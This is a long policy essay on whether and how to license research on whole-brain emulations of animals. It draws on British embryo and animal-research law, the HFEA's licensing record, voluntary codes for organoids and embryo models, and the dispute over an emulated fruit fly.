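Before granting a project licence, officials weigh the likely harm to the animals against the likely benefits of the research. They also consider whether the team could do the research without live animals, use fewer of them or hurt them less. Each procedure gets a severity rating, such as mild, moderate or severe.

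The worry about emulations is that they might suffer, so the animal law is in one way a better model than the embryo law, which protects embryos that nobody thinks can feel anything. With an emulated mouse, as with a living one, officials would have to decide whether the knowledge is worth the pain. They can only do that if they have some idea how much pain there is. Sandberg's principle of analogy would let them start by assuming that a procedure hurts the emulation as much as it would hurt the living animal. People who doubt that software can feel anything would object that this weighs imaginary harm against real benefits.

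The 1986 Act also shows how a legislature can draw a firm line where the science is uncertain. It protects larval fish once they can feed themselves, which zebrafish can do about five days after fertilisation. By strict analogy, an emulation of a week-old larva would need a licence, but one of a four-day-old larva would not. A laboratory can tell which side of the line it is on, even though nobody thinks that zebrafish suddenly become sentient on the fifth day.

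### What an emulation licence would contain

The table sets out one way to adapt the British embryo rules, with the weighing of harm and benefit taken from the animal law.

| Part of the scheme | Human embryos | Emulations (illustration only) |
|---|---|---|
| A crime without a licence | Creating, keeping or using an embryo | Running a whole-brain emulation of a vertebrate or cephalopod, or passing on a copy that is ready to run |
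| Beyond any licence | Growth after the primitive streak appears; putting an embryo in an animal | Hurting an emulation for entertainment; emulating a person who did not consent |
| Purposes | Seven medical and scientific aims | Studying brain disease; developing treatments; replacing experiments on living animals; finding out whether emulations can suffer |
| Main test | Using embryos is necessary | No simpler model would answer the question, and the benefit justifies the assumed harm |
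| Who is accountable | One named supervisor | One named supervisor, with a named deputy |
| Where | Premises listed in the licence | Computers listed in the licence, with a record of every run |
| Time limit | 14 days, not counting storage | A total of simulated time, counted across all copies |

The time limit would have to be in simulated time, because a fast computer might run a day of a fish's life in a few minutes. It would also have to count the total time across all copies, because a hundred copies that run for an hour each may suffer a hundred times as much as one. The limit could exclude time in storage, as the embryo law does for frozen embryos, because a saved emulation that nobody is running has no experiences on any of the usual views.

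Emulations might be easier to inspect than embryos in one respect. An inspector cannot watch everything that happens to an embryo, but the computer running an emulation can record every stimulus and every simulated second for the inspector to read later. That record would cover only the listed machines, though. The HFEA's inspectors could accept a promise about a lock because an embryo is in one place and nobody can duplicate it, but a researcher could copy an emulation onto another computer overnight and the official record would not show it.

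That is why the table lists passing on a working copy as a crime. The rule would be awkward for a field that publishes its code. A statute that covered only running a model would let people share the code, but investigators would have to catch them while a model was running or find evidence afterwards.

Someone also has to decide who needs their own licence. The embryo law's licence covers people who work under the supervision of the person responsible. If many people could start a run from their own desks, the animal law's personal licence would suit a large emulation project better, because an authority could withdraw one person's permission without closing the project.

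### Private money, Parliament and public names

Unlike a society's guidelines, a licensing law does not depend on funders, employers and journals to enforce it, so it still applies when a field's funding changes, as happened in British fertility treatment. In the 1990s most clinics belonged to the National Health Service or to the doctors who ran them. Now, according to the HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026), most are private, many belong to groups with outside investors, and patients pay for 73% of treatment themselves. Clinics needed a licence throughout, whereas rules that relied on public funders would have lost much of their force.

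Startups could similarly take over more of the work on brain emulation. A billionaire who wanted to emulate a monkey would have no grant to lose, but could still be imprisoned for doing it without a licence if the law required one.

The second advantage is that elected politicians can hold a statutory authority to account. The HFEA submits its accounts to Parliament and has supplied evidence to a House of Commons committee on egg donation and freezing. The government department that sponsors it recruits its members. When the Niakan decision raised doubts about the order of approvals, a member of Parliament could ask a minister about them and get an answer on the record. Only the members of a scientific society can vote out its officers, which leaves outsiders able only to complain.

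The public can also see who made each decision. The Niakan minutes name the four people who approved the licence and report that none declared a conflict of interest. Observers can attend the authority's main meetings, and staff record them for the website. Nine of the thirteen members at the March 2026 meeting were lay people, according to the minutes in the HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026).

A lay majority would help with conflicts of interest, which are hard to avoid in such a small field. Specialists can send in written reviews and leave the decision to people with no stake in the field. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether lay members are right to discount an expert's doubts, as the committee did in the Niakan case when it approved a project that one of its two expert reviewers had not supported. The committee's reasons are public, though, so other experts can criticise them.

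Licensing also benefits researchers. A refused applicant has a right to reasons, a fresh hearing and, on legal points, an appeal to a judge. A society's guidelines can't guarantee any of these. A licence can also help researchers defend a controversial project politically. When Niakan's plan raised fears of "designer babies", she could reply that a public authority had examined it and set conditions.

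### Birch's licences and Metzinger's moratorium

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, wants licensing for work that might create artificial sentience. He led the 2021 review that helped persuade the British government to recognise octopuses and crabs as sentient in law. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he calls a being or system a "sentience candidate" if it has a realistic chance of being sentient, based on evidence that it would be irresponsible to ignore. The evidence must also be good enough to show what might harm it.

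Birch proposes that companies should need a licence if they are trying to create an artificial sentience candidate, or if their work carries even a small risk of creating one by accident. To get a licence, a company would have to sign up to a code of good practice that includes rules on transparency. If no code existed, the company would have to pay for someone to write one. Birch discusses the emulation of animal brains as one way an artificial sentience candidate could come about.

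The HFEA licenses individual projects and examines the experiments in each one, whereas Birch's scheme would license a company and use the code to govern its experiments. His approach is less burdensome and faster, which would suit a firm that changes its models every week. It is also a weaker check, because a company could satisfy the code in general and still run an experiment that a committee would have refused. An emulation law could combine the two by licensing organisations for routine work and requiring separate permission for the first run of a new vertebrate emulation or for any experiment meant to cause pain.

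Birch also argues that regulation should go further than present technology would justify on its own, because the technology can change faster than the law. This is a good reason to pass an emulation statute before anyone has emulated a fish brain. Birch would have panels of ordinary citizens, rather than experts, decide how much precaution is proportionate. A statutory authority could consult such a panel when setting its licence conditions.

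Metzinger wants to go further than licences, with a moratorium until 2050. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021) he proposes a ban on research that directly aims at or knowingly risks "synthetic phenomenology", meaning artificial conscious experience. His main reason is that copying could multiply suffering enormously while nobody has a good theory of what makes a system suffer. He expects research to refine the ban over time, and it could end before 2050 or continue after it.

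A moratorium and a licensing law can take a similar legal form. The 1990 Act already lists things that no licence can authorise, and these are small moratoriums. Parliament could put all emulation of mammals on an equivalent list and shorten the list later. However, Metzinger's ban could stop the research that would show whether it was needed. Its wording would also be hard to enforce, because someone who sincerely believes that software cannot feel does not "knowingly" risk making it conscious, and so could proceed. A law that defines the forbidden act by the size and type of the model avoids this problem.

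### Cost, delay and crude sanctions

Licensing is expensive for a small field. At the end of 2025 the HFEA had 134 licensed centres with 142 licences between them, covering both fertility clinics and research projects. Clinics help fund it through a fee on IVF treatment, which the authority planned to set at £115 for 2026–27, and the government provides a grant. Even so, the HFEA forecast a deficit for 2025–26, largely because income was lower than expected. An authority for emulation alone would have very few applications and no paying patients, so it would depend almost entirely on taxpayers.

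An existing regulator could do the work more cheaply than a new one. The Home Office already has inspectors who judge experiments on mice and zebrafish, and an emulation team usually has to deal with them before it can record from a living animal. The same office could then compare animal experiments with emulations. This matters because the animal law encourages researchers to replace live animals, which might push them towards emulations before anyone has asked whether emulations suffer too. The Home Office would need to hire people who understand emulations.

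Delay is a more serious objection for software than for embryos. Niakan's wait of four to five months was tolerable in a project that was already ten years old, but a modelling team may revise its code every day. Papers published with the HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 21 January 2026* (2026) give a sense of the normal pace. The Licence Committee, which handles the harder cases, met on 15 January and not again until 5 March. In January it postponed a decision on one embryo research centre's request to change its activities because it wanted more information.

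The same papers show how an authority can save time. A staff panel met every two weeks to deal with routine licences, and single officers approved some minor changes. In March 2026 the HFEA decided to send more simple cases to the panel. Niakan's licence covered a series of experiments, so she did not have to reapply before each step. An emulation licence could let a team change its code freely within agreed limits on species, simulated time and painful stimuli.

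The HFEA approves most applications, although people who worry about delay often assume that a regulator will mostly refuse. Another of its committees, which decides on embryo tests for inherited conditions and imports of eggs, sperm and embryos, ruled on 16 applications in December 2025 and January 2026 and refused one. These were treatment cases, so they are weak evidence of how the HFEA treats research. The high approval rate might worry someone who wants strict control, but it would also be expected if clinics know the rules and do not submit hopeless applications.

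The HFEA itself agrees with the objection that its sanctions are crude. In its briefing for the House of Lords debate in June 2026, it said that it cannot impose financial penalties. If a clinic breaks the rules, the HFEA can add conditions to its licence, but the serious options are to suspend or revoke it, which could close the clinic and interrupt patients' treatment. The HFEA has asked for the power to issue fines since at least 2023, but Parliament has not yet changed the law.

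The HFEA took no enforcement action in 2025 and received no appeals against its licensing decisions, according to its March 2026 minutes. The chair of its Licence Committee saw this as a sign that the sector complies well with the rules. But the figures would be the same if the penalties were too severe to use, so they are not proof of good compliance. The committee does sometimes use its strongest powers. In January 2026 it granted a three-year licence to a centre whose licence it had suspended less than two years earlier, and the chair praised the centre's recovery.

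This objection is weaker for emulation. An emulation laboratory has no patients halfway through treatment, and a suspended team could save its model and resume work when the suspension ended. The authority could therefore reasonably suspend a licence over a fairly small breach. A new statute could also include fines from the start.

Criminal penalties are harder to adjust. Prosecutors decide whether to bring a case, and they have to prove it to a higher standard than a regulator must meet to withdraw a licence. The HFEA's *Chief Executive's letter* (2004) describes a prosecution for keeping an embryo without a licence, which ended in an acquittal. Prosecutors in an emulation case would have to show that a particular model ran on a particular machine, and that it was close enough to a whole brain to need a licence. Their expert witnesses would come from the same few hundred specialists as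 the defendant.

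## The case for voluntary rules first and a statute later

A prosecutor would find it easier to convict someone of running an unlicensed emulation if scientists had already spent several years agreeing on what counts as an emulation. This is a reason to introduce guidelines first and licences later. Scientists would start with rules that have no legal force, a committee would apply them to real projects, and Parliament would draw on the committee's experience when writing a law. Britain regulated embryo research in that order, though it improvised more than it planned.

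### The Voluntary Licensing Authority

In 1982, four years after the birth of the first IVF baby, the British government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its July 1984 report made 63 recommendations. Peter Braude, an obstetrician who lobbied for embryo research at the time, later highlighted three of them in a talk summarised in Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here?* These were that the law should give human embryos some protection, that Parliament should legislate rather than rely on guidance, and that a statutory body should license both fertility treatment and embryo research. The 14-day rule also comes from the Warnock report.

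The committee therefore wanted a statute, and the voluntary stage came about because so many politicians were hostile. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) reconstructs the events from parliamentary records and private archives. Most of the peers and MPs who spoke in two debates that autumn opposed embryo research. According to an internal memo at the Medical Research Council (MRC), a public funder of medical research, the cabinet minister Norman Fowler worried about pressure for a moratorium. Officials understood that he would ask the MRC and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists to regulate the field themselves, as a matter of urgency. Scientists advising the MRC were already proposing this.

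The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists (RCOG) set up the Voluntary Licensing Authority (VLA) in March 1985. AIM25's *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*, an entry in an online guide to archives, explains how it worked. The VLA licensed clinics that offered IVF and researchers who wanted to use human eggs, sperm or embryos. A centre applied with a specific research proposal, and members of the authority normally visited before it decided. The HFEA later worked in much the same way, but ignoring the VLA was not illegal.

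The VLA had some influence over the field because the MRC and the Royal College had founded it. A scientist who depended on MRC grants had good reason to comply, and a doctor would not lightly defy the Royal College. A private clinic with paying patients had less to lose. It is hard to know how often anyone went ahead without approval. The archive entry mentions a 1999 agreement to destroy unsuccessful applications. If that agreement covered licence applications, the college no longer has the papers of the applicants most likely to have defied the authority.

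The government moved slowly towards the statute that Warnock had recommended. In a consultation it held in December 1986, 70% of responses favoured a statutory authority like the one Warnock proposed. A White Paper followed in 1987. Ministers avoided taking a side on research itself. The Scientist's *UK Embryo Research Law Is Now In Embryo* reported that MPs would choose between permitting experiments under strict limits and in effect banning them. The VLA became the Interim Licensing Authority in December 1988. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in November 1990, and the HFEA took over in 1991.

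### What the voluntary years achieved

Britain might well have banned embryo research without a voluntary period. In December 1984 the MP Enoch Powell introduced a bill to outlaw all use of human embryos outside the body except to help an infertile woman become pregnant. MPs backed it by 238 votes to 66 in February 1985, a month before the VLA's launch. It would have ended two research programmes that the MRC was funding, including Braude's. Opponents made long speeches until the bill ran out of time.

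Five years later Parliament voted to permit embryo research. Theodosiou and Johnson attribute much of the change to a campaign by scientists, who stressed that research would make it possible to test embryos for genetic disease before pregnancy, a technique now called preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD). In a poll in April 1985, support for embryo research rose from 32% to 51% when the question mentioned eliminating genetic diseases. Five days before the House of Commons voted in 1990, a team at Hammersmith Hospital announced the first pregnancy after such a test. The VLA may have reassured some MPs that someone was supervising the work, but nobody can separate that effect from the campaign's.

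Clinics and laboratories had been applying to the Interim Licensing Authority for licences and receiving its visitors for about six years before the HFEA opened. The authority also issued annual reports and an account of the research it had licensed between 1985 and 1989, so MPs could look up what embryo researchers did. The account is listed in the Wellcome Collection's catalogue under *Interim Licensing Authority for Human In Vitro Fertilisation and Embryology (Great Britain)*.

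People who opposed embryo research would not call this a success. Most of the MPs who voted in February 1985 wanted the research to stop, but it continued for years under a body that one of the research's funders had helped to create. A voluntary stage favours whoever benefits from research while the moral question is open. If emulated fish can suffer, they would do so without legal protection during that stage.

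The VLA also had two advantages that an emulation committee would lack. Warnock had already recommended what the statute should contain, so everyone could treat the VLA as temporary. No government inquiry appears to have done the same for emulation. The VLA's founders included a major funder and the doctors' own professional body, whereas the societies that might write emulation guidelines have much less influence over the people they would supervise.

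### Why the Nuffield Council would wait

The most direct recent argument for starting with soft rules comes from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (2026), written by a group led by Emily Jackson, a law professor at the London School of Economics. Britain's Human Tissue Act 2004 covers tissue taken from a human body but not tissue grown outside one, such as organoids, and no regulator is clearly responsible for them. Local committees make the decisions, and the group heard that they do not always feel confident doing so. It still advised against an Act of Parliament for now.

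The group's main reason for starting with voluntary rules is that today's organoids lack the biological complexity that might indicate sentience. It regards them as models of the brain and its parts rather than actual brains, so it thinks a statute would be disproportionate. Organoids may never become complex enough to need one. In case they do, the group wants regular reviews, with help from the Human Tissue Authority, which already monitors developments that might affect the Human Tissue Act.

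The council also objects to passing a separate statute for each new technology. Law reform is slow and research is unpredictable, so an Act on organoids could soon be out of date, or could leave out a related technology that raises the same questions. To take an example the council does not use, a law written to protect sentient organoids would not protect a sentient emulation, which contains no tissue. The council suggests that Parliament could instead legislate general criteria for deciding when a technology needs statutory regulation. It asks the government to work out the options with the Regulatory Innovation Office, a unit that tries to speed up the regulation of new technologies.

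Any of these options is hard to time. A law passed too early may impose limits that no real risk justifies. If it comes too late, scientists do not know what they may do, and a scandal may provoke what the council calls "knee-jerk" legislation. The council proposes preparing the legal options in advance and using them only when there is evidence of a need.

Until then, the council wanted to rely on guidance written by an alliance of organisations. It wanted research funders, journal editors and tissue banks to take part as well as regulators, because each influences a different stage of the research. It also wanted the guidance to be useful to companies, which do a growing share of the work and may have no ethics committee.

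The guidance would list indicators, which are features of an organoid or an experiment that suggest the organoid may be closer to sentience. Possible indicators include greater biological complexity, a link to a computer that lets the organoid interact with its surroundings, and an attempt to reproduce pain responses. An indicator would mean that the research needed a more thorough ethical review, not that it was wrong or had to stop.

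The council's proposed logs of organoid projects would help reviewers spot these cases if researchers updated their entries when plans changed. The council would also like a national register, but it concedes that no organisation is an obvious choice to run one and that nobody could make researchers submit entries without a change in the law.

Much of this would suit emulation. Indicators might even be easier to apply, because a reviewer can check how many of the animal's neurons a model includes, whether its pain circuits are present and whether it controls a virtual body. The council's reasons for waiting apply less well. A typical organoid is a lentil-sized ball of tissue that stands in for part of a brain, whereas an emulation is meant to work as the whole brain does, so a successful one could not be excused as a mere piece of a brain. The council would also wait for evidence of emerging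 sentience, much as the ISSCR does in its exemption for organoids, but there may never be evidence of sentience in emulations that sceptics accept.

### The embryo-model code

British scientists have tried to start this sequence for embryo models. In 2024 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Human stem cell-based embryo models* proposed three stages: embed a voluntary code, strengthen regulatory control, and then decide on a permanent scheme. Two of its proposed limits were firm. Progress Educational Trust's *Futureproofing ethical SCBEM innovation* reports that these would bar anyone from trying to use embryo models for reproduction or developing ones capable of pain or awareness.

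Cambridge Reproduction had already published its voluntary *Code of Practice* in July 2024. Kathy Niakan, whose gene-editing project the HFEA had approved in 2016, was its principal investigator, and the drafting group met 27 times. The code, which has no legal force, prohibits putting a human embryo model into the reproductive tract of a person or an animal, or growing one to viability in the laboratory. For everything else it proposes a national oversight committee of scientists, lawyers, ethicists and lay members.

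The committee would review each project before it began and let the team grow its models for no longer than the science required. Researchers would have to say in advance how they would end the experiment. Simple models would get a light review, and the committee could rely on its earlier decisions to save time. A register would record every application and publish an outline of the approved ones.

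The drafting group carefully considered a fixed limit like the 14-day rule and decided against one. Embryo models do not begin with fertilisation, so there is no obvious day from which to count, and no current model comes near the stage at which a fetus might feel pain. The group also observed that a legislature, unlike a code of good practice, has the authority to set legal prohibitions. An emulation committee could likewise limit each project's simulated time case by case and leave any absolute limit to Parliament.

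The committee's powers would be weak, however. It could not review research that began before the committee did, and it would advise researchers whose proposals it rejected to revise and resubmit them. The drafting group hopes that funders and publishers will reject work that doesn't meet the code, but they would not be required to.

At least eighteen months after the code came out, neither the committee nor the register appears to be operating, so British researchers seem to have detailed rules but nobody to apply them. In mid-2025 Sandy Starr, a consultant on the project, described setting up the committee and register as the next step (Progress Educational Trust, *Expanded oversight of embryo model research recommended*). When the ISSCR tightened its own rules that August, Starr said that funding was still "being sought" (Progress Educational Trust, *ISSCR requires expanded oversight of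 embryo models, bans ectogenesis*). The Nuffield Council on Bioethics still referred to the register as a proposal in 2026.

The VLA, by contrast, opened eight months after the Warnock report. It had space in the MRC's London offices, and the threat of a ban gave its founders a reason to hurry. Scientists who write a code of practice for emulation without that pressure should expect the same difficulty as the embryo-model group, because experts will often volunteer to draft rules, but a committee that meets every month needs funding.

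### Asilomar and China

The organisers of the 2025 Asilomar meeting on neural organoids wanted a permanent arrangement. The neuroscientist Sergiu Pasca, the legal scholar Hank Greely and fifteen colleagues had argued in *Science* that occasional reviews were no longer enough. According to the Dana Foundation, university boards examine one experiment at a time and don't see the whole field, and national academies return to a subject only when someone funds them to.

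Participants at the meeting wanted an international system with authority spread across regions, so that it would not impose Western bioethics on everyone. They also wanted funding committed for five to ten years. Patient advocates did not want research to slow down, and ethicists accepted that rigid prohibitions based on speculation could block valuable work. The participants broadly agreed on the need for monitoring, but they had chosen to spend three days discussing oversight, so their views may not represent the field.

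Governments can also issue soft rules. In April 2025 China's National Science and Technology Ethics Committee published guidelines on organoids, which the Nuffield Council on Bioethics believes are the first anywhere specifically on the subject. They require specialised ethics committees and tell researchers to monitor neural organoids for signs of emerging consciousness, using methods such as recording electrical activity and checking it against other biological markers. The guidelines do not give numerical thresholds, which makes them harder to follow. An emulation team could easily meet the monitoring requirement, because its computer can record every simulated neuron, but reviewers would still have to decide which patterns should worry them.

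### The case for no gate yet

Someone could accept all of this and still think that emulation research needs no separate approval requirement today. The debate over brain organoids offers a strong argument for that view. Organoids consist of living human nerve cells, so even people who think minds require living tissue have some reason to worry about them. The Nuffield Council nevertheless concluded that organoid research does not need a statute yet. An emulation is software, which many experts think can never feel anything, and nobody has emulated any animal. If a statute for organoid research can wait, one for emulation research should be able to wait longer.

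Even today's whole-brain fly models are crude, and there is little dispute that they are not conscious. A committee for such a small field would spend most of its time confirming that projects were exempt. Its rules would rest on guesses about which biological details matter, and researchers might be stuck with those guesses after scientists had learned better. The committee's funding might do more good if it went to the living animals in the same laboratories, which can suffer. If emulations eventually replace some of those animals, delaying the research would also prolong their use.

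Sceptics can also argue that there will be plenty of warning. Mapping a mouse brain would be too expensive to do in secret, so regulators could start work once the mapping was well under way.

This argument probably succeeds against licensing current research, since a roundworm model in a virtual body does not need an inspector. It is less convincing as an argument for doing nothing, because a zebrafish emulation may be only a few years away. Britain took nine years to get from appointing Warnock's committee to opening the HFEA. If a government waited for the first fish emulation before setting up an inquiry, it might not have a law until about a decade later, and in the meantime anyone with the file could run thousands of copies through painful experiments.

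Waiting also risks a hurried law. Powell introduced his bill less than five months after the Warnock report and won by a large majority. A video of an emulated fish writhing could have a similar effect on MPs who had never thought about the subject. They might ban harmless worm models, or define an emulation so narrowly that the law would not cover the next version.

The Powell episode supports this warning only in part. His bill followed two years of careful inquiry, and many of its supporters regarded the embryo as an unborn child, a belief that better preparation would not have changed. Preparation makes a bad law less likely but cannot rule one out. It is also inexpensive. Institutions could log emulation projects, a few societies could agree on indicators, and a public inquiry could work out what a statute should contain. None of these steps would require researchers to get permission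 for their current work.

### What would trigger a statute

The Nuffield Council would reconsider whether organoids need a statute if evidence of emerging sentience, or some other reason for one, appeared. A trigger for a statute on emulation should be an event people can recognise without first settling whether software can feel. The table lists some possible triggers.

| Possible trigger (illustration only) | Who would probably see it first | How they might miss it |
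|---|---|---|
| A team finishes a vertebrate's wiring map | Other neuroscientists | A company keeps the map private |
| A vertebrate model meets the minimum standard for an emulation | The team, then journal reviewers | The team has no reason to test its model against the standard |
| An emulated vertebrate reacts to injury, and to simulated painkillers, as the living animal does | Pain researchers | Nobody runs the experiment |
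| A team goes ahead after a voluntary committee refuses | The committee | The team never applies |
| Someone offers a working vertebrate emulation to the public | Anyone online | People share it privately |

The wiring map is the most useful trigger for a statute because it comes before anything exists that might suffer, which leaves lawmakers some time. If a team went ahead after being refused permission, that would be the clearest proof that voluntary rules had failed, and it would justify a statute even if the team's model were fairly crude. A licensing law passed after someone offers an emulation for download could do little about the copies already in circulation.

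Scientists in the field would notice most of these events before anyone else, but they have the least incentive to ask for a law. The Human Tissue Authority monitors developments in human tissue and has no reason to monitor software. In Britain the Home Office is better placed, because a team that wants to record from living fish must apply for a project licence, and the application form could ask whether the recordings will go into a whole-brain model. That question would miss teams that use only published data.

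For organoids, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics wanted the alliance to communicate directly with two government departments. Nobody has an equivalent role for emulation. The Animals in Science Committee, which advises the Home Office, could take on that role and publish a short report every year.

Ministers could still ignore the report. When an MP asked in 1986 about the VLA's first annual report, the health minister replied only that the department had "noted with interest" its contents (Hansard, 1986). The Act came more than four years later. If Parliament adopted the council's idea of putting criteria into law beforehand, and included events like those in the table, it could also require ministers to respond within a fixed time when the committee reported one.

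## Can the rules say which projects need permission?

Before a minister could respond to the first zebrafish emulation, someone would have to decide that it counted as one. With a review gate, that decision has to come earlier, because researchers need to know before they start whether to apply. Both a society and a licensing authority therefore depend on a written description of the work they control, and scientists eventually make something that fits the description badly. In embryo research, this has already happened to a court, a regulator and a scientific society.

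### An embryo that nobody fertilised

In the 1990 Act, Parliament defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Cell nuclear replacement, the cloning technique that produced Dolly the sheep, involves no fertilisation. Scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with one from another cell, and the egg may then start to develop as an embryo. After Dolly, it was unclear whether someone who did this with human cells would need a licence.

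The government thought so, and had been advised that the courts would look to the purpose of the Act rather than its literal words (Hansard, 2001). Bruno Quintavalle, a campaigner for the Pro-Life Alliance, disagreed and took the Secretary of State for Health to court. In November 2001 the High Court ruled in his favour, because the Act's definition of an embryo required fertilisation. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling two months later in *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected Quintavalle's challenge in March 2003.

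In *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, Lord Bingham reasoned that if courts took every phrase literally, drafters would have to provide for every contingency, and a court might defeat the purpose of an Act. Judges should instead read a disputed phrase in the context of the whole Act and the situation that led Parliament to pass it. Parliament had wanted to protect live human embryos created outside the body, so he read the words about fertilisation as describing when protection began, not as limiting which embryos had it.

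Bingham also had to explain how the Act could cover a technique its drafters had not provided for. Judges treat most statutes as "always speaking", meaning that their words keep their original meaning but can apply to later inventions. He cited a 1970s case in which the judge decided that a tape recording was a "document", since one of the main functions of a document is to provide information.

According to a summary of *R v S of S for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, Bingham said that judges may not guess what Parliament would have done about cloning, but may ask whether it could rationally have intended to leave cloned embryos unregulated if it had known they were possible. He thought the answer to this decisive question could only be no.

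BioNews' *Shoddy judgement from law lords* points out that some forms of mammalian cloning were well known in 1990 and that the Warnock report had discussed creating embryos without fertilisation, so Parliament could have mentioned them if it had wanted to. This is a fair criticism of Bingham's premise, but it weakens his conclusion less, because it is hard to see why Parliament would have licensed research on fertilised embryos and let anyone experiment on cloned ones. Parliament removed the reference to fertilisation in 2008.

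The Act survived a badly chosen phrase, but the final ruling came sixteen months after the High Court's. The judges also had the advantage of not having to decide what an embryo was. Fleischer (2024), in *‘No nameless horrors’*, quotes Lord Millett's remark that cloned embryos were "indistinguishable from other embryos" except in how scientists created them.

### Embryo models in Britain and Australia

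Embryo models do raise that question. Lord Steyn, another of the judges, said that Parliament meant its protection of embryos to be comprehensive, and a future court could use his words to bring embryo models under the Act. Jackson (2024), in *Regulating embryo models in the UK*, thinks this would strain the rules of interpretation, because in ordinary language an embryo is an unborn human offspring, and most scientists do not regard the models as embryos.

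The HFEA assumes that the Act does not cover embryo models. British scientists can therefore grow one for as long as they like, for any purpose, without a licence or an inspection. Jackson points out that transferring one to a woman's uterus would be unethical but not illegal.

Ministers could change this without a new Act. Section 1(6) lets them add things to the definition of an embryo by regulation when science or medicine makes it necessary or desirable. Nobody had used the power when Jackson wrote. She explains that it is unattractive because the HFEA cannot apply lighter rules to some embryos than to others, so every team working on embryo models would have to apply for a full licence before it could continue. In July 2025 the health minister Baroness Merron said the government had made no formal assessment of how to regulate the models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Human Embryo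 Experiments* (2025).

Australia's Research Involving Human Embryos Act 2002 defines an embryo more widely. An embryo can arise from fertilisation or from "any other process that initiates organised development" of something with a human genome, and it must have the potential to reach the stage at which the primitive streak appears.

In 2020 José Polo's laboratory at Monash University reprogrammed adult skin cells into structures it called iBlastoids, which closely resembled blastocysts, embryos about five to seven days old. According to *Regulation of research involving human embryos and embryo-like structures in Australia* (2023), a statement by the National Health and Medical Research Council, the laboratory contacted the council's licensing committee on 29 June 2020 and agreed in July to make no more iBlastoids until the committee had reached a decision. The committee decided in October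 2020 that iBlastoids were human embryos, and it issued a licence on 19 October 2022.

Munsie and Findlay (2025), in *Three-Dimensional Models of Implantation Using Human Stem Cells*, say that this long process directly affected the team's ability to continue its pioneering work. By the council's dates, though, the committee settled the definition in less than four months. Most of the delay came afterwards, when the regulator had to devise an application form for embryos made without fertilisation and the university had to apply. Emulation would probably be similar. Deciding that a new kind of model falls under a statute may be quick compared with working out what its licence should contain.

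The licence allows the laboratory to make up to 117,010 iBlastoids, with specific consent from the cell donors. The laboratory must stop each experiment before 14 days, or earlier if a primitive streak starts to form. NHMRC's *Report to the Parliament of Australia* (2026) counts 37,017 iBlastoids made by the end of February 2026 and shows that this was still the country's only licence for embryo models. That could be because the rules put people off, or because few Australian laboratories want to do the work.

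The same committee reached the opposite decision in 2023 about a gastruloid, a model of a slightly later stage. The gastruloid lacked some of the tissues that support an embryo, such as the placenta, so it could not develop all the parts of a normal embryo and did not need a licence. The NHMRC stresses that each ruling applies only to the particular model and to the science at the time. It also says that ensuring there was no prospect of sentience was a particularly important consideration, although the statutory definition does not mention sentience. An emulation authority that issued rulings like these would give researchers a clear answer about their own model and a fair idea of the answer for similar ones.

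Lawyers can disagree even about wording that looks plain. Fleischer lists Germany among the countries whose laws exclude embryo models by referring to fertilisation, but Munsie and Findlay cite an analysis that puts Germany among seven countries whose legal definitions may include them.

### How the ISSCR retired two terms

The ISSCR's 2021 guidelines distinguished integrated from non-integrated embryo models, a distinction the society dropped in 2025. Integrated models contained the cells that form the embryo and those that form its supporting tissues. Non-integrated models lacked some of the supporting tissues, and researchers only had to report them. The society reasoned that a model with the cells that form the placenta might one day be able to implant in a uterus.

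Clark, Cook-Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Stem cell-based embryo models*, explain why this stopped working. After 2021, laboratories made models that skipped the blastocyst stage and formed organised structures, sometimes without any placental cells. The 2021 guidelines would have classed such a model as non-integrated however far it developed. Scientists, committees, funders and journals found the guidelines increasingly hard to interpret.

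The group therefore proposed the present rule that all three-dimensional models need specialised review, in proportion to their complexity. Gastruloids moved up from reporting to review, while flat colonies of cells moved down from reporting to exemption. The society adopted the change two months after the group published its paper, and ISSCR's *Glossary* (2025) now describes both old terms as "retired". The society did not need a judge to reinterpret the old terms or a minister to make regulations. But a researcher whose gastruloids now needed review could not challenge the change in court.

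The rewritten definition still leaves some doubtful cases. Lewis and Holm (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, point out that three-dimensional models of a specific stage or structure are still exempt. A gastruloid models a specific stage, so a committee could exempt it. Clark and colleagues list it as needing review, but the guidelines do not include that list. Lewis and Holm want the society to add a note that a model needs review if it is designed to imitate the organisation of a whole embryo, even if some tissues are missing.

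They also describe how work can escape review without anyone intending it. Committees usually look at one protocol at a time, so if a laboratory develops the parts of an embryo model in separate projects, it may not be obvious from any one project that the work is leading to an embryo model. Lewis and Holm suggest a "consultation trigger", which would require researchers to notify the committee when they plan a step that should make a later model significantly more complete.

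This problem would be worse in emulation, where different groups often publish the parts. One team maps the brain, another models how its neurons fire, and a third builds a virtual body. A rule that covered only the finished emulation would place the whole burden on whoever connected the parts. Eon Systems, for instance, assembled its simulated fly from components that other researchers had published.

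### The dispute over Eon's fly

In March 2026 Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, appeared to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The Carboncopies Foundation's reply, *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploated*, defines an emulation as an artificial system that reproduces all the relevant behaviours of another system by recreating its internal dynamics "at some level of detail". For example, a program that emulates an old home computer reproduces it faithfully enough to run the original software.

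The foundation admits that its definition leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The relevant behaviours depend on what the emulation is for. A fly model that predicts feeding accurately enough for one laboratory might be useless to another that studies learning.

The foundation's main objection to the demonstration was that the virtual body already had controllers for walking and grooming. The brain model only switched them on and off, so even random signals might have produced fly-like behavior. In the foundation's view, a proper test would look inside the model, for example by checking whether its internal compass behaves like a living fly's or whether it changes state in the same circumstances as the fly.

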